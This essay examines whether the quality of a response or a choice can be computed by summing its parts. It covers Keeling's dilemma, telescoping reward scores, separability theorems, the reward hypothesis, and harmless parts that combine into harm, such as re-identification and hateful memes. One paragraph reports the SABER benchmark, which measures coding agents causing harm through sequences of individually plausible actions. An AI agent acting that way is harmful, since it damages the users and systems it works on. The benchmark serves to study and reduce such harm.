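Roger Crisp accepts that many everyday reasons vary but denies that the basic ones do. A derivative reason is one that a more basic reason explains. For example, a remark's funniness might be a reason to make it only because it would give people pleasure, so a joke that gives nobody pleasure doesn't show that any basic reason has changed. Crisp thinks moral theorists should look for ultimate reasons that we can safely add, and he counts honesty and justice among them, according to Keeling. In *Atomism About Value*, Alm (2004) similarly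 argues that a feature always contributes the same amount to moral value if its contribution doesn't depend on any other fact about value.

This reply is hard to refute, because philosophers have no agreed list of ultimate reasons. If someone finds a reason that varies, Crisp can say it was derivative. Crisp has also proposed protecting fixed weights by treating the enablers and disablers as parts of one larger "whole" reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the worry that a reason made of so many facts will seldom occur twice, and if it doesn't, knowing its fixed weight helps little with new cases.

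In *A Holist Balance Scale*, Tucker (2022) lets the weight of each reason depend on the context but still adds the weights. In Tucker's example, an act that benefits only Bert has 10 units in its favor, and so does an act that benefits only Ernie. An act that benefits both has 18, because each benefit counts for less when more people receive one. If each benefit weighs 9 when both men receive one, addition gives the right total.

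Dalia Drai argued in 2018 that anyone who combines holism with a scale has no principled way to find the weight a reason has apart from any context. Tucker replies that we can work backward from our judgments about which acts are permissible, as scientists often do with things they can't observe directly. This is a reasonable way to explain judgments we have already made. But to predict a new one, we also need to know how the context changes the weights, which the instruction to add doesn't specify.

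### Keeling's dilemma

Keeling's argument is about what a sum with fixed weights can represent. He begins with a bomb that would destroy all life on Earth. It has one switch in London and another in Chicago, and goes off if the switches are in opposite positions. Both are now up. Two villains, unaware of each other, plan to flip one switch each at midnight. If exactly one gets past the guards, we ought to panic. If both do, the switches will match again and the bomb won't go off.

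Let w₁ be the weight of the London villain's success and w₂ the weight of the Chicago villain's. In this version of the model, a sum of exactly zero is enough to justify panic.

| Who gets past the guards | Sum of the reasons to panic | What the sum has to be |
|---|---|---|
| Both | w₁ + w₂ | below 0 |
| London villain only | w₁ − w₂ | 0 or more |
| Chicago villain only | −w₁ + w₂ | 0 or more |
| Neither | −w₁ − w₂ | below 0 |

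Whatever the weights are, the sum in the first row plus the sum in the last row equals zero. But both sums have to be below zero, and two negative numbers can't add up to zero, so no weights work. If we change the rule to require a sum above zero, the two middle rows give the same contradiction, since two positive numbers can't add up to zero either. Keeling notes that this is a well-known problem in machine learning, where it limits what a simple weighted sum can classify.

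Adding a fixed bonus or penalty, b, to every row wouldn't help. The first and last rows would then add up to 2b, and so would the middle rows. But 2b would have to be below zero for the first pair and zero or more for the second.

Keeling doesn't think this case refutes the model. A defender of the model can reply that the real reason to panic is that the bomb will explode, and that the villains' movements matter only because of this. His main argument uses more ordinary cases.

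In some cases, either of two reasons is enough. If you promised your grandmother that you would give money to homeless people when you could afford to, and you now meet someone who needs it, the promise would be enough reason to give, and so would kindness. Other cases require both reasons. If a court asks you to confirm that you saw the defendant plotting against the state, confirming it would be dishonest if you didn't see it, and unjust if the state is illegitimate and the defendant had good cause. You ought to confirm it only if doing so is both honest and just.

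When only one factor is present, the sum is either w₁ − w₂ or w₂ − w₁. These are opposites, so if one is above zero, the other is below it. But in each of Keeling's cases, the verdict has to be the same whichever factor is present. This is possible only if both sums are zero, which means that the weights are equal. With both weights set to 1, we get:

| Factors present | Sum | Verdict if either is enough | Verdict if both are required |
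|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 2 | Act | Act |
| One | 0 | Act | Don't act |
| Neither | −2 | Don't act | Don't act |

Only the verdict on a tie differs. If a tie is enough to justify acting, the model is right about the homeless person and wrong about the witness. If it is not enough, the reverse is true.

A defender could deny that one of these kinds of case exists, but Keeling thinks either denial would create problems. If two sufficient reasons can never occur together, something must prevent it, and it is hard to see what could do so without one reason interfering with the other. If two insufficient reasons never combine into a sufficient one, we have little need to add reasons up, because we could act whenever we had one sufficient reason.

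### Repairs to the model

Keeling also considers letting the treatment of ties vary from case to case, but the weights can't determine which treatment applies because they are the same in both kinds of case. Saying that a tie is enough whenever either factor is enough on its own would be circular. Ranking the factors, so that the more important one breaks the tie, fails because the same two factors can appear in both kinds of case. The witness needs both honesty and justice, but if an examinations office swapped your low grade with your friend's high one, either honesty or justice would be enough reason to tell your friend. We could leave ties to individual judgment, but the theory should state any principle that judgment follows, and without a principle the verdict is arbitrary.

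Another repair adds a constant to the sum, which makes the model more or less likely to recommend any act. The constant must be negative in cases that require both factors and positive in cases where either is enough, so no single constant works for both. Keeling also objects that the constant acts like an extra reason that doesn't correspond to anything we notice when we deliberate.

Making the weights imprecise doesn't help either. Suppose each weight lies between 0.5 and 1. With one factor present and the other absent, the sum could be anything from −0.5 to 0.5. If we act whenever some choice of weights gives a positive sum, either factor alone is enough. If we act only when every choice of weights does, both factors are required. We then face the same dilemma in choosing between these rules.

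The last repair counts an absent factor as 0 instead of −1. If the promise and kindness each weigh 10, the total is 10 or 20 when at least one is present, which gives the right answer about the homeless person. But if a case requires both factors for acting to be right, neither weight can be above zero, and two such weights can't have a positive sum. If a total of zero were enough to act, it would also be enough when neither factor was present, which is wrong in both cases.

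Keeling concludes that we should reject the additive model, but he may dismiss the constant too quickly. In one of his cases, you are meeting a secret agent who will be wearing a grey trench coat and a nuclear disarmament badge, and you need to see both to identify her. Suppose the odds that a woman in the pub is the agent are 1 to 20 before you notice her clothes, and each clue multiplies the odds by 10. One clue raises them to 1 to 2, which is too low, and both raise them to 5 to 1. In another case, either of two clues is enough to conclude that your son smoked marijuana at a party. If the odds start at 1 to 4, one equally strong clue raises them to 5 to 2. Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition, so the same weights work in both cases with different starting points. Using these starting points isn't circular, because they are just how likely each conclusion was beforehand. Leitgeb's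 *The Additive Logic of Epistemic Reasons* defends a theory of this general kind, in which the strengths of non-overlapping reasons for belief add up and determine how much the odds change.

In decisions about what to do, other reasons can provide the starting point, such as the cost of giving money away. Keeling limits his argument to cases where such background considerations balance out, and he sees no reason to think that they don't in his examples. But a balance that exact must be rare. The bomb case is harder for the model, because no starting point can make the model fit it. If cases like it occur among ultimate reasons, a sum of fixed weights can't represent them.

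### Fixed scores without a sum

We could also keep a fixed score for each factor but combine the scores in some way other than adding them. For the witness, we might use the lower of the scores for honesty and justice. For the gift, we might use the higher of the scores for kindness and promise-keeping.

Robinson asks whether anyone can give up additivity in this way while keeping atomism. Suppose the verdict on an act is the lower of its scores for honesty and justice. If justice scores 2, raising honesty from 5 to 9 makes no difference. If justice scores 10, the same change raises the verdict by 4. We can say that honesty made the same contribution both times only if "contribution" means something other than the difference it made to the result. Robinson argues that a defender of this option has to explain what "contribution" does mean. He considers whether W. D. Ross's theory, in which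 several basic moral considerations each help to make an act right or wrong, could explain this.

In practice, a judge may not need to decide how much each moral reason contributes. The judge can score honesty and justice separately and take the lower score. But this works only if each factor can be scored without knowing about the other, and a disabler, which stops another consideration from counting as a reason, can make that impossible.

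### Giving someone bad news

Suppose a user pastes a scan report into a chat late at night and asks what it means. The report says that cancer has spread to the liver. The user will see a specialist in two days. Candor, kindness and risk all bear on how to answer.

A grader might give 4 points for stating the finding plainly and 3 for comforting the user, and take off 5 for frightening them. If the finding frightens the user, an answer that states it plainly and then offers comfort gets 4 + 3 − 5 = 2. An answer that offers only comfort scores higher, with 3. We could correct this by changing the weights, but other problems would remain.

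The sentence "Nothing here needs a decision tonight" is true and kind when it follows a plain statement of the finding. If the answer omits that statement, the user may well conclude that the scan was fine, and leaving the sentence out would improve the answer. No fixed score for the sentence fits both cases, because it would have to be positive in the first and negative in the second. In Dancy's terms, candor about the finding is an enabler, because it allows the comfort the sentence gives to count in its favor.

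The user's question about what the report means also gives us a strong reason to explain the finding. If the user had added that they wanted to hear about survival rates only from the specialist, the reason to include them would be much weaker and might disappear.

Risk can be a reason for or against saying something alarming. With the cancer report, the risk that the user will panic is a reason to leave out unrequested survival figures. If the scan had shown a clot in the lung, the danger from the clot would be a reason to tell the user bluntly to get emergency help. A fixed penalty for alarming language would count against the best answer about the clot.

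Crisp could say that the ultimate reasons here are the user's welfare and respect for their wish to know, and that these count in the same way in every version of the case. He may be right, but a grader usually has to judge welfare from features of the answer, such as how plainly and gently it states the finding. On Crisp's view, these features would be derivative reasons, which can count differently from case to case. Taking the lower of two scores for candor and kindness would prevent a soothing but evasive answer from winning. But the grader would still have to check whether the answer stated the finding before deciding whether the comforting sentence was kind.

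## Can any overall score be rewritten as a sum over parts?

In one sense, the answer is always yes. Take any way of scoring responses and apply it to every prefix of a response, meaning the text up to the first token, up to the second, and so on. Then credit each token with the change in score that came with it. For a response of three tokens, let s₀ be the score of an empty response, s₁ the score after one token, and so on:

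s₃ = s₀ + (s₁ − s₀) + (s₂ − s₁) + (s₃ − s₂)

The equation holds for any numbers, because s₀, s₁ and s₂ each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. It also works with sentences or reasoning steps in place of tokens.

Scores that have nothing to do with quality can also be rewritten as sums. Suppose a grader gives 1 to a response with an odd number of words and 0 to a response with an even number. If the first word contributes +1, the second −1, the third +1, and so on, the contributions always add up to the score. The word "not" contributes +1 in one place and −1 in another, depending only on how many words come before it. This is a context-dependent sum, meaning that each part's contribution may depend on the other parts. Strict additivity is a much stronger condition because each part must contribute its standalone value wherever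 it appears.

### Scoring a response as it unfolds

A telescoping sum is only as informative as its prefix scores. An ordinary reward model's scores before the last token are mostly noise, so Nikulkov trained the running score to predict the final one.

Nikulkov sets the score of an empty response to zero and defines a token's contribution as the change in the running score when that token is added, so the contributions add up to the final score. The training adds two penalties. One grows with the gap between the running score and the final score, and the other grows with the jump in score from one token to the next. Accuracy at picking the better of two half-finished responses rose in all seven models tested, to as much as 88.9%, while accuracy on complete responses changed by at most 0.6 percentage points.

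Some of these contributions are easy to interpret. For the question "What is the capital of Italy?", the answer "Rome" gets the highest final score. In "It is Rome", the first two words lower the score and the third raises it sharply. Adding "GA" after "Rome", which changes the answer to a city in the US state of Georgia, lowers the score again.

But a running score is a forecast, so it depends on what the model is likely to write next. Suppose a careful model opens with "Ibuprofen works well for headaches", then adds the warning about warfarin 80% of the time and otherwise stops. With the values used for the warfarin answer, the forecast after the opening sentence is 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × (−6) = +3.6. If the running score starts at zero, the opening contributes +3.6 and the warning +2.4. For a careless model that adds the warning only 20% of the time, the opening contributes −3.6 and the warning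 +9.6. The contributions differ even though both models wrote the same answer, which is worth +6 with the warning and −6 if it stops after the opening.

Nikulkov also found that the forecasts' errors shrank as a response went on but did not reach zero. The score often jumped at the marker that ends the response, because until then the model could still have added something right or wrong. Part of the final score is therefore assigned to stopping, which is not a sentence or a claim. The errors were also correlated with the running scores, so the models were not fully using the text they had seen.

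Mathematical solutions are also hard to score step by step because, as Nikulkov notes, there is no clear standard for steps after the first error. In one of Nikulkov's examples, x + y = 3 and x is greater than y by 1. A faulty solution reaches 2y = 2, concludes that y = 2, and then calculates x = 2 + 1 = 3. The mistake is clearly at y = 2, but it is less clear whether the next step is correct, since it follows properly from a wrong number. On ProcessBench, a test of finding errors in mathematical solutions, a version trained only on whether final answers were right scored 44.9 out of 100. The best model in the comparison trained on labels for individual steps scored 78.3.

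### Three ways to divide the warfarin answer

Even without forecasts, each part's contribution to a telescoping sum depends on the order in which we add the parts. In the warfarin answer, sentence A (which recommends ibuprofen) contributes −6 if we add it first and +1 if we add it after sentence B (the warning).

The usual way to avoid choosing an order is to use the Shapley value, which averages a part's marginal contributions over every possible order.

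| Method | Sentence A | Sentence B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add A first | −6 | +12 | +6 |
| Add B first | +1 | +5 | +6 |
| Shapley value | −2.5 | +8.5 | +6 |

With two parts, the Shapley value gives each part its standalone value plus half of the interaction. The interaction here is +7, so A gets −6 + 3.5 = −2.5 and B gets 5 + 3.5 = 8.5. The sentences in a ten-sentence response have 3,628,800 possible orders, so people often estimate Shapley values from a sample of them.

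All three methods would reach the correct total whatever values we gave the four possible responses. So when a grading system's contributions add up to its overall score, that is not evidence that quality is additive.

Contributions that add up to the overall score can also be poor guides to editing. Cutting sentence A would lower the answer's score from +6 to +5, even though A's Shapley value is −2.5. An editor needs to know how much the score would drop without each sentence, which is 1 for A and 12 for B. Those drops add up to 13, more than twice the answer's score.

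### Choosing the parts to fit the total

Contributions in a telescoping sum can vary with context, but Brown shows that even a sum of fixed values is easy to find if we can choose the parts. His parts are claims, and he counts a less specific claim as part of a more specific one. For example, "The dose is under 10 mg" is part of "The dose is 5 mg", because the second can't be true unless the first is.

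Brown illustrates the method with a view he attributes to Kant, that happiness makes things better when the happy person is virtuous and worse when the person is vicious. He gives the four possible cases values of 6, 4, 2 and 0. Happiness adds 2 for a virtuous person and takes away 2 for a vicious one, so no fixed value for happiness will do. But we can instead use four claims that each rule out one case, and Brown's formula gives them these values:

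| Case | Value of the case | Value of the claim that this is not the case |
|---|---|---|
| Virtuous and happy | 6 | −2 |
| Virtuous and unhappy | 4 | 0 |
| Vicious and unhappy | 2 | +2 |
| Vicious and happy | 0 | +4 |

If someone is virtuous and happy, the claims that rule out the other three cases are worth 0 + 2 + 4 = 6. If someone is vicious and happy, the sum is −2 + 0 + 2 = 0. The method works for any number of cases with any values.

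This looks like cheating, since we found the values of the parts by working backward from the wholes. Brown considers the objection that in a truly additive theory, the values of the parts should explain the value of the whole. He replies that he is discussing only whether the numbers match. He also finds it implausible that the values of the parts explain the value of the whole, because the smallest parts are the claims with the least information, and we should evaluate things with more information.

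Brown concludes that additivity matters only when at least some of the parts are complete, meaning that they can exist on their own. Being red is incomplete, because nothing can be red without being a particular shade of red. A quarter of a painting is complete, because the painter could cut it out and hang it by itself. Brown also counts the parts of a song as complete, since a band could play just the introduction. Additivity is a real claim about paintings, and probably a false one, because a painting may be good due to the contrast between its two halves even though neither half contains any contrast.

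Sentences are complete in this sense. A model can send the warfarin warning as its entire response, so the +5 describes a response it could give. Politeness is incomplete, because no response can be polite and nothing else. We can therefore test strict additivity on sentences, but for properties such as politeness, the standalone values in the equation may not describe any possible response.

Incomplete parts also tend to overlap, which leads to double-counting. Suppose we say that two claims together are always worth the sum of their separate values. If both claims are the same claim X, then X is worth twice as much as X, which is possible only if X is worth nothing. Brown points out that this rule makes every claim worthless. A corrected rule subtracts what the two have in common:

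v(X and Y) = v(X) + v(Y) − v(X or Y)

If a rubric gives 5 points for warning against ibuprofen and 3 for identifying a dangerous drug combination, a response that explains why someone on warfarin should avoid ibuprofen gets 8 points. But if every response that meets the first criterion also meets the second, then meeting at least one of them is the same as meeting the second, which is worth 3 points. Subtracting those 3 points gives a corrected total of 5 + 3 − 3 = 5.

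### When the list is fixed

Brown's method needs as many parts as there are cases, so that each case has its own number to adjust. A grader with a fixed list of criteria has far fewer parts than cases. Ten yes-or-no criteria allow 1,024 combinations, but a weighted sum has only ten weights, and perhaps a constant, to match 1,024 values. If the weights are also fixed, nothing can be adjusted to make the sum match the right values.

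Suppose the only parts allowed in Brown's example are virtue and happiness, each with one fixed value when present and another when absent. Then "virtuous and happy" and "vicious and unhappy" should have the same combined score as "virtuous and unhappy" and "vicious and happy", because both pairs include the same four values. But the first pair adds up to 6 + 2 = 8 and the second to 4 + 0 = 4.

A better list of factors can sometimes fix this. We could replace happiness with "gets what they deserve", which is true of happy virtuous people and unhappy vicious ones. Giving 4 points for virtue and 2 for getting what one deserves then reproduces all four values. As Brown reports, the philosopher Graham Oddie proposed calling value additive if at least one list of independent factors works this way.

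Oddie also found a pattern that no such list can reproduce. Suppose it is good when a person is both virtuous and happy, and the other three cases (only virtuous, only happy, or neither) are equally worthless. Any list for four cases has two factors, each with two options. Let the good case combine options X and Y, and let X′ and Y′ be the alternatives. Since X with Y′ is worth the same as X′ with Y′, X and X′ must have equal values. Replacing X with X′ in the good case should then make no difference, but it makes the case worthless. A grader who gives credit only when every criterion is met uses a scoring rule of this form.

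Brown thinks Oddie's definition is arbitrary. For example, five cases could never be additive in Oddie's sense, because five is prime and we can't divide them into combinations of independent factors. This is a fair complaint about a general theory of value. But anyone who writes a rubric has chosen to accept a similar but stricter restriction, since the same list of criteria has to work for every response.

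### The separability test

A scale can hide additivity, so we still need a way to tell whether a fixed list of parts could work on some scale, not just the grader's. Suppose two warnings are worth 5 points each but only 6 together, because the grader rarely gives high marks. The interaction is 6 − 10 = −4. If we stretch the top of the scale so that 6 becomes 10 while 5 stays at 5, the interaction disappears. A rescaling is allowed as long as better responses still get higher scores, but the same rescaling has to work for every response.

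Stretching cannot undo a reversal like the one with the concert and the play. If replacing X with X′ improves a response in one context and makes it worse in another, X′ would need a number both higher and lower than X's. Separability is the condition that such reversals never happen, so the surrounding parts never change which version of a part is better. A sum is also impossible if the replacement helps in one context and makes no difference in another, because the two numbers would have to be both different and equal.

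The warfarin answer contains such a reversal, so it fails the test, and no rescaling can make its overall score a sum of the values of its two sentences.

Passing the test does not guarantee a sum. Suppose a response consists of one of three explanations followed by one of three warnings, and graders rank the nine combinations from 1 (worst) to 9 (best):

| | Vague warning | Clear warning | Detailed warning |
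|---|---|---|---|
| Poor explanation | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Fair explanation | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Good explanation | 5 | 7 | 9 |

In this example, a better explanation always raises the score, and so does a better warning, but the scores can't come from adding a value for each. If they did, poor + clear would be greater than fair + vague, because the graders scored them 3 and 2. Fair + detailed would also be greater than good + clear, because the graders scored them 8 and 7. Adding these two inequalities and canceling "fair" and "clear" from both sides shows that poor + detailed should be greater than good + vague. But the graders gave poor + detailed a 4 and good + vague a 5.

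*Topological methods in cardinal utility theory* (Debreu, 2013), which first appeared in 1960, proves a theorem for cases where at least three parts matter and each can vary smoothly. If our ranking of the options for any group of parts never depends on the remaining parts, we can write the overall value as a sum. The numbers for the parts are then fixed, apart from the choice of zero and unit. R. Duncan Luce and John Tukey covered the case of two parts in 1964. Their conditions include what is now called double cancellation, which the nine combinations violate.

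These theorems are surprising because additivity follows from judgments about which option is better, without anyone having to say how much better. Sentences don't vary smoothly, however, so a set of responses could pass every separability test and still not fit a sum. A clear reversal does show that no sum fits, and two pairs of responses are enough to find one.

### Which aggregation rules are sums in disguise

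An aggregation rule turns the scores of the parts into one overall score, and the separability test shows which rules we can convert into sums. We can convert a product of positive scores, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. If accuracy scores 4 and clarity scores 8, their product is 32. In logarithms to base 2, this becomes 2 + 3 = 5. A larger score has a larger logarithm, so the sum ranks responses in the same order as the product.

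The conversion fails if scores can be zero or negative. Suppose we multiply the clarity of an explanation by the value of what it explains. Greater clarity then makes good advice better and instructions for a crime worse, which is a plausible account of how clarity affects harm. If the content has zero value, clarity makes no difference.

A minimum can't be rewritten as a sum either. Suppose the overall score is the lower of the scores for honesty and justice. The same improvement in honesty raises the overall score when honesty is lower, but leaves it unchanged when justice is lower. In a sum, that improvement would have to add the same amount in both cases.

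| Rule | Can rescaling turn it into a sum? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Yes | It is already a sum |
| Mean of a fixed number of scores | Yes | Multiply by the number of scores |
| Mean of a varying number of scores | No | Adding a sentence worth +1 lowers an average of 5 but raises an average of −3 |
| Product of positive scores | Yes | Take logarithms |
| Product that can be zero or negative | No | A higher score on one part may help, hurt or do nothing |
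| Minimum or maximum | No | A change may matter in one context and not in another |
| All criteria must hold | No | Meeting one criterion matters only if the response meets all the others |

We can still use addition to apply an all-must-hold rule. With ten criteria worth one point each and a pass mark of ten, only a response that meets every criterion passes. But totals of 0 and 9 both fail equally, so the verdict is not just a rescaled total, and it is not itself a sum over the criteria.

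Rescaling also assumes that the scores for the parts don't depend on one another. The probability a language model gives a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and taking logarithms turns this product into a sum. But each token's probability depends on the tokens before it, so this is again only a context-dependent sum.

### Goals as sums of rewards

Researchers have asked much the same question about goals. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that we can think of any goal as maximizing the expected total of such rewards. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), Bowling, Martin and colleagues worked out the conditions that someone's preferences must meet for this to be true.

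They consider preferences between histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and between gambles on histories. They begin with four conditions from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice:

- Completeness: for any two gambles, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: preferences don't go around in circles.
- Independence: mixing two gambles with the same third gamble doesn't change which is better.
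- Continuity: if one gamble is better than a second and the second is better than a third, some mixture of the best and worst is exactly as good as the middle one.

If all four conditions hold, we can give every history a number, its utility, so that the person prefers gambles with higher expected utility. The reward hypothesis then follows directly from the same telescoping sum as before, with the reward for each step defined as the utility of the history after that step minus the utility before it. Bowling and colleagues point out that computing this reward can require remembering everything that has happened.

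Most reinforcement learning instead uses rewards that depend only on the latest step. For these, Bowling and colleagues prove that a fifth condition is both necessary and sufficient, given the other four. It implies that when a step t comes before a history h, the utility u has this form:

u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

Here r(t) is a fixed reward for the step, and γ(t) is a number from 0 to 1 that discounts everything after that step. If γ is always 1, the utility of a history is the sum of the rewards for its steps, as in strict additivity. A lower γ lets a step shrink or cancel the value of what follows, but no step can turn something bad into something good.

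We can apply this to the warfarin answer by treating each sentence as a step and assuming that the answer is worth +6 in either order. If the warning comes first, we need 6 = 5 + γ × (−6), which requires γ = −1/6. If the recommendation comes first, we need 6 = −6 + γ × 5, which requires γ = 2.4. Neither value is between 0 and 1.

Bowling and colleagues also discuss an earlier example in which a program faces two situations with the same two actions available in each. Its designer wants it to take a different action in each situation, but doesn't mind which goes where. No fixed rewards can express this preference, for the same reason that no weights work for Keeling's bomb with two switches. Similarly, a long answer can use British or American spelling but shouldn't mix them, so we can't give "colour" a fixed score. Later work showed that describing the situations in more detail can solve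 the original problem. For spelling, we could give fixed scores to parts such as "British after British" and "American after British", which works because these parts contain the interaction.

Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, restate a theorem showing that such examples exist in every finite environment of the standard kind. In each environment, at least one way of dividing a program's possible strategies into acceptable and unacceptable ones cannot be expressed with rewards that depend only on the latest experience. They also argue that a single reward, such as 7, has meaning only through the preferences between strategies that the rewards represent together.

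The four basic conditions can also fail, for example when there is a limit on average harm, and then even a telescoping sum has no utilities to use. Suppose a developer wants a model to be as helpful as possible while keeping its average harm at or below 1. One way of answering has a helpfulness of 4 and a harm of 0, and another has a helpfulness of 10 and a harm of 2. The developer prefers the first because the second breaks the limit. Now suppose that in either case the model stays silent half the time, with no help and no harm. The averages become 2 and 0 for the first and 5 and 1 for the second. The developer now prefers the second, which is more helpful and within the limit, and this reversal violates independence. Bowling and colleagues give an example with the same structure and conclude that goals with such limits don't always fit the hypothesis.

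Completeness is also open to doubt. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) observes that accepting the reward hypothesis rules out goals that involve incomparable values, and recommends staying open to other ways of describing goals. Bowling and colleagues mention justice and mercy as values that may be incomparable, and distinguish this from being indifferent between an apple and a banana. If a developer has no preference between a more helpful response and a less harmful one, but isn't indifferent either, then scoring both on a single scale makes a judgment that the developer hasn't made.

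## How can harmless parts make a harmful whole, or harmful parts a harmless one?

In the warfarin answer, a warning keeps a dangerous sentence from doing harm. Statements that are unobjectionable separately can also do harm together. The interaction formula measures the size of such effects but doesn't explain them. The explanation matters to anyone who judges responses, because only some harmful combinations show signs of the harm in their individual parts.

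### Three facts that identify a person

The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney found that sex, date of birth and five-digit ZIP code together probably singled out 87% of people in the United States, or 216 million of the 248 million in the 1990 census. The figure fell to 53% with town in place of ZIP code, and to 18% with county, according to the Data Privacy Lab's *Identifiability Project*. Golle's *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population* used the 2000 census and found a lower figure of 63% for the ZIP code version.

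Sweeney (2000), in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, explains the result by counting. One voter list covered 2 sexes, 5 ZIP codes and 36,500 possible dates of birth. That makes 365,000 combinations for only 54,805 voters. If we assume for simplicity that the voters fall evenly across the combinations, we can estimate how many of them each set of facts would single out:

| Facts known | Voters per combination | Voters singled out |
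|---|---|---|
| Sex | 27,400 | 0% |
| ZIP code | 11,000 | 0% |
| Sex and ZIP code | 5,500 | 0% |
| Date of birth | 1.5 | 22% |
| Date of birth and sex | 0.75 | 47% |
| Date of birth and ZIP code | 0.30 | 74% |
| All three | 0.15 | 86% |

Real ages cluster, so the true percentages would be lower, but the table shows how much one fact's contribution can vary. A voter's sex identifies nobody on its own or with the ZIP code. It singles out another 25% of the voters when added to the date of birth, and another 12% when added to both the date of birth and the ZIP code.

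The information in these facts does add up. A fact that halves the number of candidates carries one bit, and we can add the bits of independent facts. Cook estimates in *Bits of information in age, birthday, and birthdate* that the three facts carry 29.7 bits, which is enough to tell about 870 million people apart. But the loss of privacy is not proportional to the number of bits. Going from 100 million candidates to 50 million takes one bit, as does going from two to one, but the first step has almost no effect on a person's privacy and the second identifies them.

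To do harm, someone also has to connect the facts to a name. AboutMyInfo's *How unique am I?* reports that Sweeney identified the medical records of William Weld, a former governor of Massachusetts, by finding his date of birth, sex and ZIP code in a voter list. *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (Schneier, 2013) reports that Sweeney's team later named 241 (42%) of 579 volunteers who had given these three facts alongside their DNA data. This is well below 87%, probably in part because not everyone appears in a public list. So the harmful combination can include a part that a judge never sees. A response that gives a patient's date of birth, sex and ZIP code is more dangerous where voter lists are public.

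### Secrets split into shares

As personal facts accumulate, an observer can at least see the number of people they could describe shrink. Secret sharing, which Adi Shamir and George Blakley invented independently in 1979, gives no such clue. It divides a secret into pieces called shares, which reveal nothing about the secret until someone has a chosen number of them and can recover it in full.

In the simplest version, the secret is a yes or a no. We flip a coin and write down the result as the first share. For the second share, we write the same result if the secret is "yes" and the opposite result if it is "no". Each share is equally likely to be heads or tails whatever the secret is, so we learn nothing from either one alone. With both, we can learn the secret by checking whether they match. Keeling's bomb, which goes off when its two switches are in opposite positions, has the same structure.

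Shamir's method works because two points determine a straight line. Suppose the secret is a number from 0 to 10, say 7. We choose a slope at random from the same range, say 4, and calculate 7 + 4x for x = 1, 2 and 3, keeping the remainder after dividing by 11. The three shares are 0, 4 and 8. Anyone with the first two can see that the slope is 4 and work back to x = 0, which gives 0 − 4 = −4. Adding 11 gives 7, the secret. But someone with only the first share knows just that the secret and the slope add up to 0 or 11. Every possible secret fits this with exactly one slope, and all the slopes were equally likely, so the share doesn't rule out any secret. With a quadratic curve instead of a line, it takes three shares to recover the secret.

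Suppose the secret opens a bank account and publishing it is worth −100. With two shares, each is worth 0 alone and the pair is worth −100, so the interaction is −100. With the quadratic version, every pair is also worth 0, so someone could check every share and every pair without finding anything wrong. A better judge of single shares wouldn't help, because a single share contains no information about the secret. The joint meaning of ordinary sentences is rarely hidden this completely, but the method proves that completely harmless parts can make a harmful whole.

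### Many harms too small to notice

Harm can also build up from parts that are all alike. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagines a thousand torturers with one victim each. Each victim starts the day in mild pain, and each torturer turns a switch on their victim's machine a thousand times. No victim can feel the difference a single turn makes, but after a thousand turns every victim is in severe pain. In a second version, each torturer instead presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer just as much as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse.

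Parfit thought the torturers still act wrongly. One explanation is that a pain can get worse without the sufferer noticing. If each of the thousand turns is worth −1 and the severe pain is worth −1,000, the values add up exactly. The case is then strictly additive rather than an organic unity, and anyone who thinks the torturers are harmless has wrongly counted each −1 as zero.

Parfit's other explanation is that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself. A single turn could then be worth exactly zero. But some turns must make the victim worse off when they happen, even if the victim can't tell which. The total change in the victim's condition is the sum of the changes at each turn, and a thousand zeros add up to zero.

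If a single turn on a pain-free victim is worth zero, the whole differs from the sum of the values each turn has alone, and the case meets Moore's definition of an organic unity. It is still quite different from his example of cruelty. The turns are interchangeable, and their effect depends on the total electric current, which we can add up before we ask how bad the result is. Cruelty has no such total, because one person's pleasure and another's pain don't combine into a larger amount of anything.

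Responses can do harm in the same way. Suppose a user with flu asks what to take, and a model recommends a cold remedy, a hot drink and ordinary tablets, each providing 1,000 mg of paracetamol per dose and taken four times a day. Each recommendation alone stays within the usual adult limit of 4,000 mg a day, but together they come to 12,000 mg, which can cause fatal liver damage. A judge could catch this by adding up the doses, but would miss it by scoring the safety of each recommendation separately and adding up the scores.

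Actions can combine in this way too. *SABER* (2026) is a benchmark for coding agents, language models that carry out software tasks by themselves. One of its measures is the rate of harm that emerges from a sequence of individually plausible actions rather than from one obviously unsafe command. This rate averaged 21.0% across models and ranged from 5.7% to 37.6%.

### Memes and their harmless look-alikes

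Unlike a date of birth or a dose of paracetamol, which means the same thing whatever surrounds it, the caption of a meme can change meaning with its picture. *The Hateful Memes Challenge* (Kiela, Firooz and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of "love the way you smell today" over a photograph of a skunk. The caption is a compliment and the photograph is harmless, but together they are an insult. A picture can also determine which of two senses a word has. *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?* (2025) describes a meme in which "blast" appears next to a man in traditional dress and suggests an explosion, and a racist stereotype, though the word would just mean a good time next to friends at a concert.

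Kiela and colleagues at Facebook built a set of 10,000 memes to test whether models could detect hate of this kind. They began with more than a million images from public groups and removed any with slurs, which are hateful whatever the picture shows. Annotators recreated the remaining memes with stock photographs, and other annotators rated them. A meme counted as hateful if it attacked people for a characteristic such as race, religion or disability.

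For each hateful meme, the annotators then tried to make harmless look-alikes by changing only the picture or only the caption. For example, replacing the skunk with roses makes the compliment sincere. In the test set, 40% of the memes are hateful only when picture and caption are combined, 10% are hateful because of one part, 40% are look-alikes and 10% are other harmless memes. Since the same caption can appear in both a hateful meme and a harmless one, a judge who reads only captions has to get one of them wrong.

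We might hope to do better by scoring the picture and the caption separately and adding the scores. Another of Kiela and colleagues' examples shows why this can fail. They describe three of the combinations below, and the fourth is easy to fill in:

| | Tumbleweed in an empty desert | Crowd of people |
|---|---|---|
| "Look how many people love you" | Mean | Kind |
| "Look how many people hate you" | Harmless | Mean |

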